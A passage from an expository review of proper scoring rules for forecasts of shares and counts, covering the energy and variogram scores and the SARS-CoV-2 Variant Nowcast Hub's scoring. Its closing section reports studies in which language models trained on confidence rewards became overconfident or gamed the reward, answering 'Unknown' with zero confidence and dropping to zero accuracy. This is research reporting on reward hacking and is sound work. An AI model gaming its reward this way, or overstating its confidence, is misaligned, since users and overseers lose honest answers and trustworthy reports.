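The double bars denote straight-line distance, and the exponent β is usually 1. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains that a forecaster could minimise the first term by reporting a single point, but the second term rewards it for expressing uncertainty. For a single quantity with β = 1, the formula gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), popular in weather forecasting.

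Waghmare and Ziegel state that the energy score is strictly proper for exponents between 0 and 2, as long as the average of ‖X‖^β is finite. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so that condition always holds for them. At exactly 2 the score stops being strictly proper. Let m be the mean of the report and V its total variance. Then

E‖X − y‖² = ‖m − y‖² + V and ½ E‖X − X′‖² = V

The variances cancel, leaving ‖m − y‖², which is the squared error of the mean. On the earlier example with three equally likely outcomes, the expected scores are:

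| Report | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes, equally likely (honest) | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| The mean, for certain | 0.327 | 0.107 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0), for certain | 0.377 | 0.213 |

With an exponent of 2, a forecaster can claim to be certain of the mean, which it knows will not happen, and lose nothing.

An organiser can compute the score on the raw shares or on log-ratios. Both versions are strictly proper, because each set of shares without zeros corresponds to exactly one set of log-ratios. But they weight errors differently, since confusing 1% with 2% hardly matters on raw shares but counts as an error by a factor of two on log-ratios. The log-ratio version also can't be computed when a share is zero, so raw shares are the safer default.

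Software such as the R package that Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, describes replaces the expectations with averages over the forecaster's draws. How the average treats the second term matters if there are few draws. With m draws, there are m² ordered pairs if each draw is also paired with itself, and m(m − 1) if not. Waghmare and Ziegel give the version that divides by m(m − 1), which is unbiased when the draws are random. A forecaster that can choose its draws can exploit it. With two draws of one party's share and an exponent of 1, the score becomes

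½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|)

This is zero whenever the outcome lies between the two draws. A forecaster that submits 0% and 100% therefore gets a perfect score every time, while one whose belief is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points expects a score of about 0.028 from honest draws. Dividing by m² gives the 0%-and-100% pair a score of 0.25. If a language model writes out its own draws, the organiser should divide by m², or ask the model for a distribution and take independent draws from it.

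### Shares that move together

One way to score these forecasts is to score each share separately with a proper rule and add up the results. Dawid and Musio show that the sum is proper, but that it is strictly proper only if the distributions of the individual shares determine their joint distribution. Often they don't, so the sum is often not strictly proper.

Suppose each of four parties, A to D, will get either 30% or 20% of the vote, with equal chances. The forecaster believes that A and B rise and fall together, so the result will be (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3). It could instead report that A and C rise and fall together, which would make the result (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3). Each party has the same distribution in both reports, so scoring each party separately and adding the scores gives both reports the same total, whatever the result. But a coalition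 of A and B wins either 60% or 40% of the vote under the honest report and always 50% under the false one.

The energy score does detect the difference, because it takes into account every weighted combination of the shares, including the combined vote of A and B. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) describes the energy score with an exponent of 1 as the average, up to a constant, of the CRPS over all these combinations, or directions.

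This depends on using straight-line distance. Katz and Maierhofer compare models with a version of the formula that instead adds up the absolute gaps between shares. They describe it as a measure of joint accuracy, but because the distance is a sum over the seven shares, the score is just the sum of their seven CRPS values. Their main model, which uses the Dirichlet distribution, scored 0.0045 one month ahead, against 0.0062 for a model with normally distributed log-ratios. That supports the claim that the Dirichlet model predicts the individual shares better, but it doesn't test the model's forecast of how they move together. Waghmare and Ziegel's review lists the sum of absolute gaps among the distances for which the energy score is strictly proper, but the four-party example is a counterexample.

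### Is the energy score sensitive enough?

A strictly proper score can still penalise a mistake so lightly that forecasters have little reason to avoid it. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, review the evidence that the energy score is this lenient on errors about dependence, the way quantities move together. In the worst case in an earlier study by Pinson and Tastu, mistaking perfect correlation for none changed the score by only 7%. Ziel and Berk later reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, with the energy score performing best in their simulations.

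For ranking forecasters, the important quantity is the gap in scores relative to the random variation between questions. A percentage change is not a very good measure of sensitivity, because much of the score comes from uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 as a more sensitive test. It compares the gaps between pairs of quantities with the gaps that the forecast implies:

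VS(F, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)²

The weights wᵢⱼ are non-negative, and p here is an exponent, often 0.5. Alexander and colleagues tested the score on models of commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, with eight variables in each set. They treated each of eight models in turn as the truth and checked how well the scores identified it. Overall, the variogram score with p = 0.5 did better than the energy score and the variogram scores with p = 1 and p = 2. None of these data were shares, so the result may not hold for forecasts of shares.

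The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. The expected scores for the four parties, with all weights equal to one, show both its strength and its weakness (lower is better):

| Report | Sum of four CRPS values | Energy score, exponent 1 | Variogram score, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B move together (honest) | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0 |
| A and C move together | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.80 |
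| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), for certain | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0 |

The variogram score heavily penalises the wrong pairing, but a forecaster that falsely claims to be certain gets a perfect score even when A and B lose, because the gaps between parties are the same size either way. Adding the energy score fixes this by making the total strictly proper.

Alexander and colleagues point out that a score based on gaps between quantities also misses any error that shifts every quantity by the same amount, because the shift cancels out. Forecasts of raw shares can't have this error because the shares sum to one, but forecasts of log-ratio coordinates can.

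The energy score can also be slow to reveal overconfidence. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, forecast how far ahead Airbnb's customers booked during the pandemic, as shares of ten lead times. One model treated the pandemic's effect as an instant jump and the other as a gradual change. Over 28 forecasts, the results were:

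| Measure | Instant jump | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score on log-ratios (lower better) | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| Log density (higher better) | 21.0 | 26.4 |
| Outcomes inside the 80% intervals | 66.1% | 79.6% |

A tie on the energy score is unsurprising. If a forecaster's 80% interval for a single normally distributed quantity is so narrow that it contains only 66% of outcomes, its expected CRPS is only about 2% worse than an honest forecaster's, and 28 forecasts would be unlikely to reveal that difference. The log density penalises overconfidence more, but Katz computed it from each model's average parameters, leaving out the uncertainty about them, so it scored a slightly different distribution from the one that produced the intervals. The gradual model probably described its uncertainty better, because both the log density and the interval coverage favour it, but the log-density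 gap alone would be weaker evidence.

Competing forecasts can differ only in the dependence they predict. In *The Coupled Scaled Dirichlet Distribution*, Lakhani (2026) jointly models two compositions, the shares of trading volume and of daily price range across four US stock-index futures. One model keeps the link between the compositions fixed, and the other lets it vary with market conditions. Both give each composition the same distribution, so scoring each share or each composition separately could not have distinguished them. On held-out data, the varying model had modestly better energy and variogram scores.

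Lakhani computed the energy and variogram scores on log-ratio coordinates, which an analyst can choose in many equivalent ways. Changing from one standard set to another rotates the coordinates within each composition. Rotation preserves distances, so the energy score stays the same, but it changes the differences between coordinates and therefore the variogram score. Anyone running a benchmark that uses the variogram score on log-ratios should fix the coordinates before seeing any forecasts.

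## How should forecasts of whole-number counts with a fixed total be scored?

Ten seats can fall to three parties in 66 ways, from (10, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 10). In general, the number of ways to divide N items among K categories is

(N + K − 1)! / (N! (K − 1)!)

A seat forecast is therefore a forecast of one event with 66 possible outcomes, and the Brier and log scores remain strictly proper for it. Counts are harder to score than a football match, partly because the number of possible outcomes grows very quickly with the total and the number of categories. For example, 100 virus samples can fall into ten variants in about 4.3 trillion ways. Some outcomes are also closer together than others, so a forecaster who expected (4, 4, 2) was nearly right if the result was (5, 3, 2).

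### Three rules for the whole distribution

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the exact count vector. A forecaster doesn't need to list every probability, because a formula can supply them. If each seat goes to party j with chance θⱼ, independently of the other seats, the counts follow a multinomial distribution:

P(c) = N! × Πⱼ (θⱼ^cⱼ / cⱼ!)

Independence is a poor assumption for elections, where a national swing moves many seats at once. The Dirichlet-multinomial distribution allows for this by first drawing the shares from a Dirichlet distribution and then drawing the counts. With mean shares μⱼ and concentration φ, the variance of each count is (N + φ)/(1 + φ) times the multinomial variance. For ten seats and mean shares of 44, 33 and 23%, the two distributions give:

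| Result | Multinomial | Dirichlet-multinomial, φ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2) | 7.9% (log score −2.54) | 4.1% (log score −3.20) |
| (8, 1, 1) | 1.0% (log score −4.65) | 2.1% (log score −3.84) |

The Brier score adds up squared errors over all 66 results. The energy score, applied to counts instead of shares, measures how far the forecaster's draws lie from the actual count vector, less half their distance from one another. It is strictly proper here too, and it is the only one of the three that takes account of near misses. Suppose the result is (5, 3, 2) and two forecasters both gave it 10%. One put the other 90% on (4, 4, 2) and the other put it on (0, 0, 10):

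| Score | Rest on (4, 4, 2) | Rest on (0, 0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Log (higher better) | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Brier (lower better) | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Energy (lower better) | 1.15 | 8.02 |

Whether near misses should count depends on the use. If a majority needs exactly five seats, four is as bad as none.

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. The log score needs only the probability of the actual result, which is easy to compute if the forecaster supplies a formula but hard to estimate if it supplies only draws. The Brier score needs the sum of the squared probabilities of every possible result, and it becomes almost useless when there are trillions of them. If ten variants are known to be equally common, the most likely result for 100 samples is ten of each, and even that has a chance of only 1 in 42 million. An honest forecaster's Brier score is then within 0.00000005 of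 1 whatever happens. The energy score can be computed directly from draws, but the formula in the documentation of the scoringrules software library compares every draw with every other, which means calculating 100 million distances per outcome for 10,000 draws.

### Credit for near misses that breaks the log score

Organisers have also tried changing the log score to give credit for near misses. FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), divided each quantity into narrow ranges. According to *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019), FluSight scored each forecast by the logarithm of the total probability it assigned to the range containing the observed value and the neighbouring ranges. For the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness, the neighbouring ranges extended half a percentage point either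 way.

This "multibin" score is improper because it can reward forecasters for overstating their certainty. Suppose a forecaster believes that a party will win four, five or six seats with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the score also credits probability placed one seat either side of the result. An honest report scores ln 0.7 if the party wins four or six seats and zero if it wins five, so its expected score is −0.21. A forecaster who claims to be certain of five seats scores zero, the maximum, in all three cases.

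*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) reports that FluSight used the multibin score until its 2018/19 edition. FluSight also cut off log scores at −10 to avoid infinite penalties, which makes even the ordinary log score improper. If a result has a chance below about 1 in 22,000, the forecaster scores −10 when it occurs, whether they report its honest probability or zero. They can therefore raise their expected score by reporting zero and moving that probability to likelier results. The gain from one such result is tiny, but a large set of count vectors can contain many of them.

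### Point forecasts in whole numbers

An organiser may want a single seat forecast instead of a distribution. Suppose a forecaster's mean seat numbers are (4.4, 3.3, 2.3). Ordinary rounding gives (4, 3, 2), which is only nine seats. As with shares, expected squared error grows with the report's squared distance from the mean, so the best report is the valid one closest to it:

| Report | Squared distance from the mean |
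|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2) | 0.54 |
| (4, 4, 2) | 0.74 |
| (4, 3, 3) | 0.74 |

A forecaster can quickly find the whole-number forecast closest to the means by rounding every mean down, then giving the leftover seats to the parties with the largest remainders. Rounding up a mean with remainder r, instead of down, changes the squared distance by (1 − r)² − r², or 1 − 2r, which is smallest when r is largest. Some countries use the same procedure to turn votes into seats.

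The closest report to the mean may be a result that the forecaster thinks can't happen. Consider a forecaster who gives 40% to (2, 6, 2), 30% to (6, 1, 3) and 30% to (6, 2, 2). The means are again (4.4, 3.3, 2.3), but three common measures now have three different best reports:

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of being exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2) | **9.6** | 4.2 | 0% |
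| (6, 2, 2) | 13.4 | **3.8** | 30% |
| (2, 6, 2) | 22.2 | 5.4 | **40%** |

As with shares, the organiser needs to say in advance which measure applies.

### Reports in whole percentages

The same problem arises when forecasters must report probabilities in whole percentages. They usually can't report their exact belief, so the best they can do under a strictly proper rule is choose the allowed report with the smallest expected penalty. Under the Brier score, this is again the allowed report closest to their belief by squared distance, which they can find with the largest-remainder method.

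The log score can require something else. Suppose a forecaster's belief about three outcomes is 99.0%, 0.6% and 0.4%:

| Allowed report | Extra expected Brier penalty | Extra expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| (99%, 1%, 0%) | 0.00003 | infinite |
| (98%, 1%, 1%) | 0.00015 | 0.0033 |

Rounding the third outcome's 0.4% probability to zero is right under the Brier score, but it makes the expected penalty infinite under the log score, even though that outcome will hardly ever happen.

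Reporting probabilities in whole percentages is a bigger problem for counts because so many results are unlikely. A forecaster who thinks all 66 seat results are possible must give each at least 1% to avoid an infinite expected log loss, which leaves only 34 percentage points to show which results are more likely. With 13 seats there are 105 possible results, so every report in whole percentages gives at least one of them 0% and has an infinite expected loss. Asking for the parameters of a distribution, such as its mean shares and concentration, avoids the problem.

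### Shares forecast, counts observed

Sometimes the organiser wants a forecast of shares but can observe only counts. The US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, launched in October 2024, has dealt with this problem. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes the hub's method and first season.

Each Wednesday, modelling teams estimate what share of COVID infections belongs to each of up to ten clades, or groups of variants. They do this for every US state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, and for each day from 31 days before the deadline to 10 days after it. Each team describes its uncertainty by submitting 100 draws, each a full set of shares. Past days need estimating too because laboratories often take weeks to sequence a virus sample and report the result. The Hub therefore waits 90 days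 before scoring.

Even then, nobody observes the true shares. The Hub has only the counts of sequenced samples in each clade, and some states sequence very few. With three sequences on a given day, a clade's observed share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Scoring the submitted shares directly against the observed shares would reward a false report. Suppose a team is certain that two clades each make up half of infections, and the state sequences one sample. The observed shares will be (1, 0) or (0, 1). The honest report, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.707 from either outcome and has no spread to subtract, so its energy score is 0.707. The team could instead claim that one clade accounts for all infections, with an equal chance of either. Its draws would then average 0.707 from the outcome and 0.707 from each other. The energy score subtracts half the average distance between draws, so the false report would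 score 0.354. The team would halve its penalty by forecasting the sample's shares instead of reporting its belief about infections.

More samples reduce the gain without removing it. In each row below, the false report is the distribution of shares that the sample might show:

| Sequences | Honest report (lower better) | False report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.354 | 0.221 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.040 |

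Even with 100 sequences, the false report scores about 29% better.

Forecasts of the mean share don't have this problem. The observed share equals the true share on average, whatever the sample size, so a team still gets its best expected Brier score on the observed shares by reporting its honest mean. The Hub scores point forecasts this way.

### How the Hub repairs the score

One repair would be to ask teams to forecast the counts. They would then have to predict how many samples each state will sequence, which depends on laboratories more than on the virus. Statisticians call such a quantity a nuisance parameter. The Hub supplies it afterwards instead:

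1. Wait 90 days and record the number of sequences, N, for each state and day.
2. For each of a team's 100 sets of shares, draw 100 count vectors from a multinomial distribution with N samples and those shares.
3. Compare the resulting 10,000 count vectors with the actual counts, using the energy score.

In the one-sequence example, the honest team's draws are now (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) half the time, and its expected score is 0.354. The false report produces the same draws, so it gets the same expected score. With one sequence, the score rewards only the honest mean share. With two sequences, the honest report has a lower (better) expected score, 0.530 against 0.707, because a team that claims all-or-nothing shares never predicts one sample of each clade. The repaired score is strictly proper for the counts, but on days with few sequences it can't fully test what a team believes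 about the shares. The Hub also scores each day and state separately, so teams gain nothing from correctly describing how the shares on different days move together.

*Retrospective evaluation of variant forecasting models* (Bakis, Magee and Olesen, 2026) adopts the same repair for tests on past data. It also reports the average absolute gap between a model's draws of the shares and the observed shares, as a measure of error. That measure would make a poor reward because it has no term for the spread of the draws. Suppose a team thinks a clade's share is equally likely to be 40, 50 or 60%, there is only one other clade, and the sample is very large. The team's honest draws have an expected gap of 0.178, added over both clades, but falsely claiming to be certain of 50% lowers it to 0.133.

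The Hub considered other rules. Reich Lab's *United States SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub*, the guidelines for teams, states that an exact energy score may be infeasible because there are so many possible count vectors. It also reports that the log score was unstable in early simulations when there were many sequences. The likely reason is that the log score would have to average the probability of the actual counts over only 100 sets of shares. If 550 of 1,000 sequences belong to a clade, a set that gives the clade a 55% share makes that count 150 times as likely as a set that gives it 50%, so one or two sets that happen to be close to the observed shares can determine the score.

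Random draws also add some noise to the energy score. In Reich Lab's simulations, the worse of two models had a low but non-zero chance of getting the better score. scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* calls a score "fair" if a forecaster submitting random draws does best by drawing from the distribution it believes. The usual energy score is not quite fair because it compares each draw with itself, which slightly understates the spread. A team would therefore do best to make its random draws a little too narrow, though the effect is small with the 100 draws teams are allowed.

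### Days with partial data

By the Wednesday deadline, states may already have reported a few sequences from recent days. Suppose a team believes that a clade makes up half of infections. A state will eventually report eight sequences for a certain day, and the four already available all belong to that clade. The team expects two of the other four to belong to it as well, for a total of six out of eight. Its best report of the mean is therefore 75%, even though it believes the clade's share of infections is 50%.

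To keep the forecasts "honest", as Reich Lab puts it, the Hub's main evaluation uses only days for which no sequences had been reported by the deadline. MacArthur and colleagues found that this excluded 9.8% of the days they could otherwise have scored. The exclusion doesn't create a new incentive to misreport, because it depends only on what was known at the deadline, but it removes more days from states with fast laboratories.

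When MacArthur and colleagues scored all the days, including the partly reported ones, their overall findings were the same. But the guidelines for teams exclude those days from the main evaluation, so teams had little reason to copy the early counts. The findings therefore don't rule out that copying would have improved a team's score.

### What the Hub found

The first season ran from October 2024 to June 2025, with five submitted models and a baseline. The baseline pools sequences from the whole country and makes the same forecast for every state. MacArthur and colleagues divide each model's scores by those of its competitors and scale the results so that the baseline gets 1 and lower is better. Outside California, no model beat the baseline on the Brier score. The closest model, from the University of Massachusetts, got 1.003 on the Brier score and 0.99 on the energy score. A model from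 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), did consistently worse than the baseline. MacArthur and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was designed to forecast further ahead.

In California, two models from the state's health department did slightly better than the baseline, with Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.99. They used state data that was more plentiful and arrived sooner. Results elsewhere varied widely. The Massachusetts model's energy score was 0.79 in Colorado and 1.08 in New York.

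Only two teams submitted full distributions for all the states, so the season provides little evidence about which methods describe uncertainty best. MacArthur and colleagues also acknowledge that their relative score is not proper, because it is built from ratios. They use it as a descriptive tool and report the energy and Brier scores as well.

### What the repair leaves open

The multinomial draws assume that each sequenced sample is an independent pick from all infections. If laboratories sequence clusters of related cases, the counts will vary more than the multinomial distribution allows. The Hub advises teams to add spread to their submitted shares if they expect this extra variation. Suppose a team is certain that a clade's share is 50%, but thinks that any two samples from the same day have a correlation of 0.05. Its best submission is a distribution of shares with a standard deviation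 of 11 percentage points. Likewise, a team that thinks some clades are less likely to be sequenced should adjust its shares to match the data it expects to be reported. In both cases the score rewards a forecast of the data rather than the team's belief about infections. Anyone using the submissions to estimate infections needs to know whether teams made such adjustments.

The energy score also grows with the number of sequences. In the example with two equally common clades, a team that knows the true shares expects a score of 0.35 on a day with one sequence and about 4.0 on a day with 100. The penalty for a wrong forecast grows even faster. If a team wrongly claims to be certain of a 60–40 split, its expected score worsens by 0.014 with one sequence and by about 6.9 with 100, nearly 500 times as much.

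California supplied 9,220 sequences over the season, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska supplied one each, so average scores mostly reflect a few states. MacArthur and colleagues got similar results when they gave every state, date and forecast horizon equal weight in the average.

Unequal weights don't affect the best report if the number of sequences is independent of the shares. But if laboratories sequence more samples when a new clade is spreading, days when that clade turns out to be common get more weight. Teams would then do best to overstate its share, just as a forecaster would do best to overstate the chance of "yes" when "yes" counts double.

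### The companion study and its squared distance

*Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on past data from August 2022 to August 2024. All 12 shared information across states while allowing the states' trends to differ. Eleven beat a national baseline on average energy score. The best scored 2.00 against the baseline's 2.74, a much larger improvement than any seen outside California in the Hub's first season.

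The amount of data may explain part of the difference. US laboratories reported about 2,900 sequences a day in 2022 and 265 a day in 2024, so models had more to learn from in the earlier period. Days from that period also weigh more in the average. The companion study also scores every day with data, including days that were only partly reported at the deadline, so a model gets credit for following early counts.

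The most complex model had the best average energy score, while a simpler one had the best median. The average is safer to rely on, because a proper score guarantees only that honest reporting gives the best score on average. For example, a forecaster who believes that "yes" has a 70% chance on each of many yes-or-no questions would expect a median Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.09 from reporting 70%, but about zero from reporting 100%.

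The companion study's printed formula for the energy score appears to be missing a square root. It defines the distance as the sum of squared differences, which would give the energy score with an exponent of 2, a version that depends only on the forecast's mean. Bakis and colleagues print the formula with the square root for the same task.

This appears to be a misprint. For the energy score, the study cites the paper behind scoringRules, a package for the statistical language R. *Multivariate Scoring Rules for Simulated Forecast Distributions*, Graeter, Lerch and Krueger's code and notes for that package, states that the package's energy score equals the CRPS for a single quantity. That is true only if the distance is not squared.

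The reported scores also suggest that the study didn't use squared distances. With squared distances, the models' average Brier score of about 0.26 would imply an energy score of at least 0.52 per sequence. A state with 56 sequences in a day, the average in 2022, would then score about 29, and a state with five, the average in 2024, would score about 2.7. The models' actual averages over the whole period run from 2.0 to 3.0, which is too low for a period that includes the last five months of 2022. The study's rankings therefore probably reflect how well the models described their uncertainty, though only its scoring code could confirm this.

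## Have AI systems learned to exploit improper scores?

The answer depends on what "exploit" means. Training can distort a model's reports because the reward favours false ones or does nothing to correct them. A model can also settle on a loophole that the reward's designer didn't intend. Or it can understand how it is scored and knowingly report something it doesn't believe. Each claim needs different evidence:

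| Claim | What would count | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| The reward distorted the reports | Models with the same starting point but different rewards report different probabilities, in the direction the rewards predict | Overconfidence after training on correctness alone, in several models |
| The model settled on a loophole | The model earns more by doing something other than the task | Small models that stopped trying to answer, under rewards that made this pay |
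| The model knowingly misreported | Its reports shift to fit a stated rule while its bets stay the same | No clear case |

### Rewards for correct answers alone

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Since a wrong answer earns the same reward as "I don't know", a model does best by guessing every time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess has an expected reward of 0.25.

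This reward also affects how often a model gives each answer. The expected reward is the probability that the model gives the right answer, so the reward works like the linear score described earlier. *SanSi* (2026) points out that the expected reward is largest when all the probability is on one option.

By contrast, the reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states in words. A correct answer receives the same reward whether the model says it is 60% or 100% sure. Training on correctness alone therefore doesn't encourage the model to overstate its confidence, or correct it if it already does.

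Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this training with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Under RLCR the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score of the confidence. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. The training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also trained on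 15,000 maths problems and repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE, lower better):

| Model and training data | Tested on | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
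| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | maths | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 16.4%, 0.79 | 61.7%, 0.38 | 61.3%, 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.1%, 0.34 | 62.7%, 0.36 | 61.8%, 0.23 |

RLCR made the models much better calibrated with little loss of accuracy. Its prompt asks the model to analyse its uncertainty, but this accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Giving the same prompt to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

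Most of the overconfidence existed before training. On HotpotQA, the figures for the untrained Qwen2.5 model imply an average stated confidence of about 93%, but only 40% of its answers were right. After training on correctness alone, its stated confidence was almost 100% and its accuracy was 63%. Its calibration error fell on HotpotQA because its accuracy rose, but the error grew on the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. Part of the rise in confidence may come from wording, since Damani and colleagues asked the two versions for their confidence in different ways. With the analysis prompt, the trained model's stated confidence was about 96%.

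Calibration error can also hide the problem. The model trained on correctness alone looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, because it always reported 85–100% confidence and happened to get about 90% of the answers right.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained three other small models on a range of rewards. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, while the RLCR reward produced well-calibrated models. They also tried strictly proper rewards that penalise overconfidence more lightly than underconfidence, or the reverse. The models tended to err in the direction with the lighter penalty, which is good evidence that the shape of a reward influences stated confidence.

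The problem extends to forecasts of world events. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3 models on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, and found that rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse. (A proper reward doesn't always prevent overconfidence either, because GRPO can cause it by itself, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found.)

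Strong evidence shows that training on correctness alone leaves models overconfident. The evidence is weaker for the claim that models learn to state false probabilities because doing so increases their reward, since a correctness-only reward doesn't score the stated probability. A direct test would use an improper score as the reward, such as the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and check whether its reports went to 0% and 100%.

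### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

A benchmark that counts only correct answers creates the same incentive to guess, even if nobody trains on it, because developers choose and promote models that score well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines how established benchmarks treat "I don't know" and argues that they should stop penalising appropriate expressions of uncertainty. It proposes that each benchmark state a confidence threshold t in its instructions. Tan and colleagues analyse a version in which a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t / (1 − t).

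With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right answer earns 1. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the threshold because otherwise only a model that is always right could be best at every threshold.

Training a model to answer or abstain around a single threshold doesn't teach it how to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They also warn that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop improving at them.

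### How a wrong answer can beat an honest attempt

Rewarding a model for both its answer and its stated confidence creates a new problem, because the model chooses which answer its confidence is about. It can be perfectly calibrated without trying to answer the question, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and honestly reporting 0% confidence.

Whether this pays depends on the reward. Suppose the model has a chance p of being right if it tries, and reports p honestly. Its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so under RLCR its expected reward is

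p − p(1 − p) = p²

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so trying is never worse. If the log score replaces the Brier score, the expected reward for an honest attempt is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 50% this is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The table compares the two rewards with a third that doubles the Brier penalty:

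| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + double Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model scores higher by giving up when its chance of being right is below 50% under the doubled Brier penalty, or below about 65% under the log penalty. The doubled Brier penalty is bounded, so bounding the penalty isn't enough to prevent this. A right answer must never score lower than a wrong one given with the same confidence. At 10% confidence, the reward with the log penalty is −1.30 for a right answer and −0.11 for a wrong one, while the RLCR reward is 0.19 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one.

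Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus for correctness closes the loophole for any bounded proper score. No bonus is large enough for the log score, because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Tan and colleagues get around this by multiplying the log penalty by about 0.19, and they suggest keeping confidence between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%.

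They also show that RLCR is equivalent to a set of quizzes with different thresholds. Stating a confidence of c means answering every quiz with a threshold t below c and abstaining from the rest. If each quiz has weight 2(1 − t), the total is RLCR's reward: 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If a model honestly reports its chance of being right, it answers only quizzes with a positive expected score, so its expected reward is at least zero, which is what it would get by abstaining from every quiz.

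### When models found the loophole

Damani and colleagues first saw this happen in a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It was right 34.4% of the time with the Brier penalty. With the log penalty, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every question, and its accuracy fell to zero. The prompt had told the model that it could give this invalid answer if it was really unsure, so it didn't have to discover the loophole itself.

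The same log reward didn't cause a collapse on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier penalty, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign that the model was giving up on purpose.

Tan and colleagues then found the loophole in use on ordinary datasets. These are their results for Qwen2.5-3B, with accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions:

| Reward | DeepMath | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs |
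|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53%, 39%, 42% | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 51%, 38%, 40% | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% |
| Correctness + double Brier | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 0%, 0%, 0% | 20.2%, 6.2%, 2.0% |

In some responses, the model wrote "Unknown" and gave a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA, the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, compared with training on correctness alone. The larger drop on hard questions fits the incentive well, because an honest attempt at one was more likely to have a negative expected reward.

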